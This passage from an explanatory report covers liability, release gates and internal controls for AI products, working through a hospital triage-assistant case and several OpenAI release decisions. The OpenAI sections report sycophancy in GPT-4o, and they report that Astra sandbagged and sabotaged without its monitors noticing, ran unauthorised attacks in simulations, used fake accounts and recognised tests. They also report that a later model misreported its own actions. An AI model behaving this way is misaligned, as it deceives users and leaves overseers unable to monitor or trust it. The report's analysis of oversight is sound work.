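Its weakness is that both parties often control the same risk. The hospital could have hired the nurse, and the vendor could have refused to switch the assistant on without one. The exclusion for safeguards also covers only those that were "agreed". If the contract requires a nurse and the hospital assigns nobody, the hospital bears the loss. If the vendor gives in during negotiations and deletes the requirement, the hospital has no agreed safeguard to neglect, and both the vendor and the patients lose their best protection.

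### Does a signed risk acceptance protect the vendor?

Suppose the vendor gives in, but first gets the hospital's chief executive to sign a risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision by a named person to go ahead despite a stated risk. The document lists the 12 errors in 1,000, the expected 24 missed messages a month and the advice to wait.

The signed risk document gives the vendor good protection against the hospital. The hospital can hardly claim later that nobody warned it, or that it would have acted differently if it had known. But the document covers only the risk it describes. It won't help much if the vendor left out a worse result, if the error rate was really 42 in 1,000 because of sloppy testing, or if the model developer later replaced the model and nobody tested the assistant again. The person who signs must also have the authority to accept the risk, and a project manager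 may not.

The acceptance gives the vendor almost no protection against the injured man. He didn't sign it, and the chief executive had no right to waive his claim. A court might assign more of the fault to the hospital because of the acceptance, and in some American states that could reduce the vendor's share of the damages. But the man's lawyer can also use it to show that both companies knew the danger and went ahead. In a serious case, that might support punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish the conduct.

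It would usually be a mistake for a vendor to put nothing in writing to protect itself, because a court may order it to produce its test results anyway. If the vendor runs its tests through lawyers to keep them confidential, as Workday did with its bias tests, it still has to tell the hospital about the danger. Without the letter and the signature, it would have no proof that it had shared the knowledge that makes it liable.

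### The hospital case under three rules

Suppose the man's losses come to $3 million. The vendor's contract caps its liability at a year's fees, $120,000, and the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor against patients' claims. The hospital's chief executive has signed the risk acceptance.

| | Contract alone | US negligence and product law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can he claim from? | Only the hospital, if he has a contract with it | The hospital, the vendor and perhaps the model developer | The vendor, and the developer if its model was defective |
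| What must he prove? | That the hospital broke a promise to him | Carelessness or a product defect, and that it caused his injury | A defect and that it caused his injury, with help from presumptions |
| Does the signed acceptance defeat his claim? | No | No | No |
| Who pays him first? | The hospital | Each company at fault | The vendor, for the whole sum if he chooses |

If contracts alone decided who paid, the vendor would owe little or nothing. The patient has no contract with the vendor. The hospital could recover at most $120,000 from it, and probably nothing, since the vendor delivered what the hospital ordered. The hospital would bear at least $2.88 million of the loss, or the patient would if the hospital had promised him nothing. The vendor would have little financial reason to fix the misread abbreviation.

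American law lets him sue the vendor directly, but he must first persuade a court that the vendor owed him a duty of care or that the assistant counts as a product. There is some precedent for the duty. IAPP describes a case over a data breach in which a judge found that Accenture, which ran security systems for the hotel company Marriott, owed its own duty to Marriott's guests, partly because it was closely involved in those systems. If he claims that the assistant's design was defective, the vendor might answer that the hospital declined the nurse check. That defence would probably fail under the New York cases on optional safety devices, because the vendor would struggle to show that the assistant was safe in normal use without the check.

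A jury might award the patient $3 million and put 60% of the fault on the hospital, 30% on the vendor and 10% on the model developer, making their shares $1.8 million, $900,000 and $300,000. In some states he could collect the full amount from any one of them, while in others he would bear the loss if one couldn't pay. He would also have to prove that prompt treatment would have prevented the damage to his heart, which is obvious for some patients and close to guesswork for others.

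Now suppose the hospital is in the EU, and the vendor put the assistant on the market in spring 2027. The man can claim the whole $3 million from the vendor without showing that it was careless. Under the EU directive, the vendor can't use the cap, the risk acceptance or the hospital's refusal to use the nurse to reduce his claim. The vendor's best argument would be that the assistant wasn't defective, because no triage system catches everything and the assistant's error rate might be no worse than the staff's. But the man wasn't told to expect an assistant running without the checks its vendor had advised.

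He can't normally use the directive against the hospital, which only used the product, so he would have to sue it under national negligence law. The hospital might count as a manufacturer if it had the assistant built for it or put its own name on it, which many hospitals would want to do.

The indemnity could then shift the cost back to the hospital. The directive stops a contract from limiting what the injured man can claim, but it doesn't stop two companies from agreeing which of them will ultimately bear the cost. If national law enforces the indemnity and the hospital can pay, the vendor gets its $3 million back. In the United States, the vendor can recover its $900,000 the same way, although some states enforce a promise to cover another company's own negligence only if the wording is very clear. The hospital would then bear nearly all of the cost under all three rules, and the vendor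 would again have little reason to fix the abbreviation. The EU rule still helps the patient, because the risk that the hospital won't pay falls on the vendor rather than on him.

A $3 million claim is worth at most $500,000 if the vendor has only that much and no insurance. Insurance could increase the money available, and the insurer could make the vendor more careful, for example by refusing cover unless a clinician checks urgent messages. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that insurers can sometimes reduce harm in this way, even though insured companies have less to lose from an accident. He expects a smaller effect for ordinary product accidents, because customers already punish companies that sell dangerous products. That reason is weaker here, because the hospital may never learn which patients the assistant harmed, and it can't punish the vendor for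 harm it doesn't know about. An insurer that relied on claims to learn of the danger would have the same difficulty.

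## Internal controls that hold under deadline pressure

Courts and insurers would never learn of most of the harm in the hospital case, so much depends on the vendor's own internal controls. A control holds if it can stop a launch that senior people want, but not if it only produces a document.

A rough way to test a control is to count how often it has stopped anything. If one product in ten should be held back, a review that catches every such product would pass 40 in a row only about 1.5% of the time. If a vendor's reviewers have approved its last 40 launches, either its products are unusually safe or the review doesn't work.

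### What makes a control bind

A threshold is most useful if the vendor sets it before anyone knows the results. Suppose the vendor writes in January that it won't launch if the assistant misses more than 5 urgent messages in 1,000. When the tests in May show 12, anyone who still wants to launch has to argue openly for changing the rule. Without the number, the same people can say that 12 is about what they expected, and they may believe it. A threshold fails if it measures the wrong thing or if the team repeats the test until the product passes. If it is so strict that no product meets it, exceptions become routine and the number stops mattering.

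Someone also has to have the authority to block a launch. It helps to give this to one named person, because a committee can approve a launch without any member feeling responsible for it. But she will have more incentive to approve than to block, since everyone sees the delay if she blocks a good launch and knows who caused it, while the harm from a bad launch comes later and probably nobody traces it to her. Her pay therefore shouldn't depend on the launch, and anyone who overrules her should have to do so in writing. She needs a deputy too, so that a manager can't get around her by scheduling the decision while she is on holiday.

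Vendors can require a written risk acceptance from their own executives who want to launch despite a missed threshold. Signing makes the executive read the result and take responsibility for the decision. The control weakens when signing becomes routine, or when the form has no expiry date and a temporary exception lasts for years.

A staged release gives the system a small share of the work first, for example 10% of messages in June, half in July and all of them in August. The stages act as a control only if a bad result in June stops the July expansion.

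Finally, people are more willing to stop a system when stopping it causes little disruption, which is why a tested rollback plan matters. Untested plans tend to fail on details. For example, the model developer may have retired the older model that the vendor meant to restore.

### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how exceptions become normal, a process she called normalization of deviance. The damage engineers first found to the space shuttle's booster seals was a departure from the design. They analysed it and decided the shuttle could fly safely with that much damage, and the shuttle flew again. They then judged the next flight against the damage they had already accepted, so slightly worse damage looked like a small change.

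The 24 successful flights were weaker evidence for the judgement than they seemed, because a design with a 4% chance of disaster on each flight would complete 24 flights safely about 38% of the time.

Vaughan's most important claim is that the people involved mostly followed the rules. They held the required reviews and recorded their reasons, and she didn't think they knowingly traded lives for the schedule. If she is right, hiring more conscientious people or enforcing the procedures more strictly wouldn't have been enough. She studied only one organisation, and she reconstructed its decisions knowing how they ended. But investigators of the *Columbia* disaster in 2003 found that NASA had come to accept another fault, foam breaking off the fuel tank, in much the same way.

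The hospital could drift like this within months. Suppose the assistant runs with the nurse check and misses 4 urgent messages in the first month, then 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. If managers compare each month only with the one before, they see an increase of two every time and can blame chance. By the sixth month the service is barely better than the old staff, who missed 15. To catch this drift, someone outside the team should compare every month with the original figure of 4.

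### Who pays the tester?

A threshold is of little use if the people measuring against it skew the results. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its emissions and report them to the regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator and 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

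- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same audit firms' work under both systems, so the improvement didn't come from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

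The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, and they were the most likely to face penalties once the regulator knew their true emissions.

AI developers usually choose their outside evaluators and often pay them. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and may hope to be invited back. Assigning evaluators at random, paying them centrally and repeating their tests would each remove much of that dependence. Unlike an inspector measuring a chimney's emissions, which change from day to day, a second evaluator can run the same test on an identical copy of the model.

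But the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each change, so an AI scheme that copied only the central pool might achieve less. Gujarat also had numerical limits, plenty of auditors and a regulator that could punish plants. AI has few agreed limits, and few organisations can test the most advanced models. Changing how evaluators are paid wouldn't give them more time with a model, or stop it from behaving differently when it recognises a test.

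The hospital's vendor faces a smaller version of the problem. Its testers can report to the board instead of the head of sales, but they still work for a company that needs the contract. The hospital can help by hiding some of its test messages from the vendor.

### Three decisions at OpenAI

#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. It did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called this decision "the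 wrong call".

The trial was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the trial results it reviewed included similar ratings, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well.

The rollback worked better. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and could see the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

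Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes the missing test as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely. That is a fair reading, though OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline. Outsiders also can't check how many testers objected, how strongly, or whether any could have blocked the launch. OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block future launches, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

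#### Astra

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 relied on a threshold it had defined beforehand. Under its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, a model has Critical cyber capability if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets from a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company acted because it couldn't rule out that Astra had this capability, so the restrictions didn't require proof that the model was dangerous.

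OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and adopted a rule that deals well with time pressure. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they are still debating it. OpenAI had reason to want faster alerts because it learned of the Hugging Face attack only a week after it happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*.

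The decision to resume depended less on independent judgment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed the Critical rating and said the company itself judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September, with its most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a small group of testers. A spokesperson told Forlini that the precautions had delayed the release by some weeks.

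OpenAI published evidence for its judgement. In a test of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. That weakens one of the safeguards OpenAI was relying on.

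*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that outside tests later that month were less favourable than OpenAI's own. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In one simulation, it used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation, and the institute's tests differed from OpenAI's, so both sets of results could be right. They still show why a developer's own tests shouldn't be the only evidence for a release.

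On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card, the technical report on the model, that it had updated some of its alignment tests since the launch, and it added Astra's results on the new versions. Outsiders can read such results, but they can't tell whether OpenAI would have judged the same safeguards sufficient if it had not wanted to sell the model that week. OpenAI can also change the standard it uses to make that judgment. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the Preparedness Framework as reflecting the company's "evolving practices".

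#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

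Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay. This is only partly right, because OpenAI dropped this version but planned to build later ones from the same base model.

In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they rarely blocked a launch directly. In 2026, the day before its developer conference, it cited deception as a reason not to launch an update. OpenAI appears to have kept the promise it made after GPT-4o, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists blocking safeguards among its controls. The promise was easier to keep because customers could already buy GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI had something new to sell without the update.

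Outsiders can't repeat the tests on a model that OpenAI never released, or confirm that the company chose its threshold before seeing the results. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but argues that no company should make it alone, because competitors may not show the same restraint.

### What large companies disclose

Most companies reveal much less about their controls than OpenAI did. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, hoping to match each mitigation (an action to reduce a risk) with the risk it addressed. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one mitigation, but rarely in enough detail to allow this.

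Only 68 of those companies acknowledged any specific AI risk, so at least three must have reported a mitigation without naming any of the 24 risks the study looked for. None of the 100 mentioned that competition might lead developers to release unsafe systems. Of the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which a system acts against its designers' or users' goals.

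The study measures what companies publish, and a company may have good controls that it keeps private. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was listed on a stock exchange. Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which mitigation addresses which risk. A hospital could ask its vendor for the same thing in terms it can check, such as "a nurse reads every flagged message within an hour" instead of "we use human oversight."

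Publication might also change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8%, relative to similar European companies, after they had to start reporting them. Emissions are easier to compare than AI risks, so the effect could be smaller for AI.

### A shared body to test models

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry polices its brokers.

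Such a body could do for AI what the central pool did in Gujarat, by collecting fees from every developer and choosing the testers itself. The developers would still have influence if they ran it together, and random assignment wouldn't help if they all preferred an easy test.

The body would also need the power to act on a failed test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other measures, such as a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. In Gujarat, the threat of enforcement came from the regulator.

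Competition law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, supports joint testing and agreements to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold. But companies that agree to hold back products may look like a cartel restricting supply. Felstead warns that even the possibility of an antitrust case could deter useful cooperation, and wants American authorities to say clearly what they allow.

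OpenAI's 30 November proposal for shared safety checks would first test how well people can monitor a model, which is sensible given what OpenAI found with Astra. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that the proposal specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence needed to pass. Developers will find it harder to agree on these once one of them has a model waiting on the checks.

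Clients can act now by requiring an independent assessment whenever they buy AI from an outside vendor, as Lauren Kornutick of the research firm Gartner advises in TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026).

### A release gate for the hospital

A release gate is a set of conditions that a system must meet before it goes live and keep meeting afterwards. The hospital and vendor should write theirs into the contract before they have test results or have announced a launch date. Two named people run the gate: the vendor's clinical safety lead, who reports to the vendor's board, and the hospital's chief medical officer. Both must approve the launch, and either can withdraw the assistant without the other's agreement.

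| Step | Threshold | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Replay one past month, with about 2,000 urgent messages and nurses checking as they would in use | No more than 8 missed | Fix the fault and retest on a different month |
| Check the nurses' workload | No more than 5,000 flagged messages a month, each read within an hour | Add nurses or improve the flagging |
| Rehearse the way back | Staff can take over every message the same day | No launch |
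| Run on 10% of messages for a week | No messages lost or cut short, and nurses keep to the hour | Stay at 10% until fixed |
| Run the full service | No more than 8 missed a month, and no more than 3 of 500 hidden test messages | Withdraw the same day |

The limit of 8 misses comes from comparing the assistant with the current staff, who miss about 15 urgent messages in 2,000. If the assistant and nurses together miss 4, as the vendor expects, they will pass the replay about 98% of the time. If they are no better than the current staff, they will pass only about 4% of the time. Five attempts would raise that chance to 17%, so a failed test must lead to a fix and a retest on new messages. Without the nurse check, the expected number of misses is 24, and the assistant would almost certainly fail.

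The 10% stage is short because staff still handle the other 90% of messages. Compared with a full launch with the nurse check, a month at 10% would lead to about ten more missed messages, and a week would lead to two or three more. A week includes only about 50 urgent messages, too few to measure the error rate, but it should expose practical faults such as a web form that cuts messages off.

Once the service is running, the hospital compares replies with later emergency admissions to find misses. If this check finds only half of them, a count of 8 means there were 16. So each month a hospital analyst also adds 500 old urgent messages to the queue, without telling the vendor or the nurses which they are. This copies the repeat measurements in Gujarat. A service working as expected would miss about one of the 500. Four or more misses trigger withdrawal, and a service whose miss rate had risen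 to 12 in 1,000 would reach that threshold about 85% of the time.

The two monthly limits would together cause a false alarm about once every two years, but they could still fail to detect a slow decline. If misses doubled to 8 a month and the hospital found them all, its count would exceed the limit in only about two months out of five. The gate therefore also triggers at 19 misses over any three months, which would catch that decline about 87% of the time. Both boards then review the results against the original 4 misses a month.

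The vendor repeats the replay whenever the model or its instructions change. The two boards can agree to change a threshold, but not for a launch that is already scheduled, and no one can approve a service that is expected to do worse than the current staff. The hospital also has to keep enough of those staff available to take over the same day if either officer withdraws the assistant, which will use up part of the savings it hoped for.
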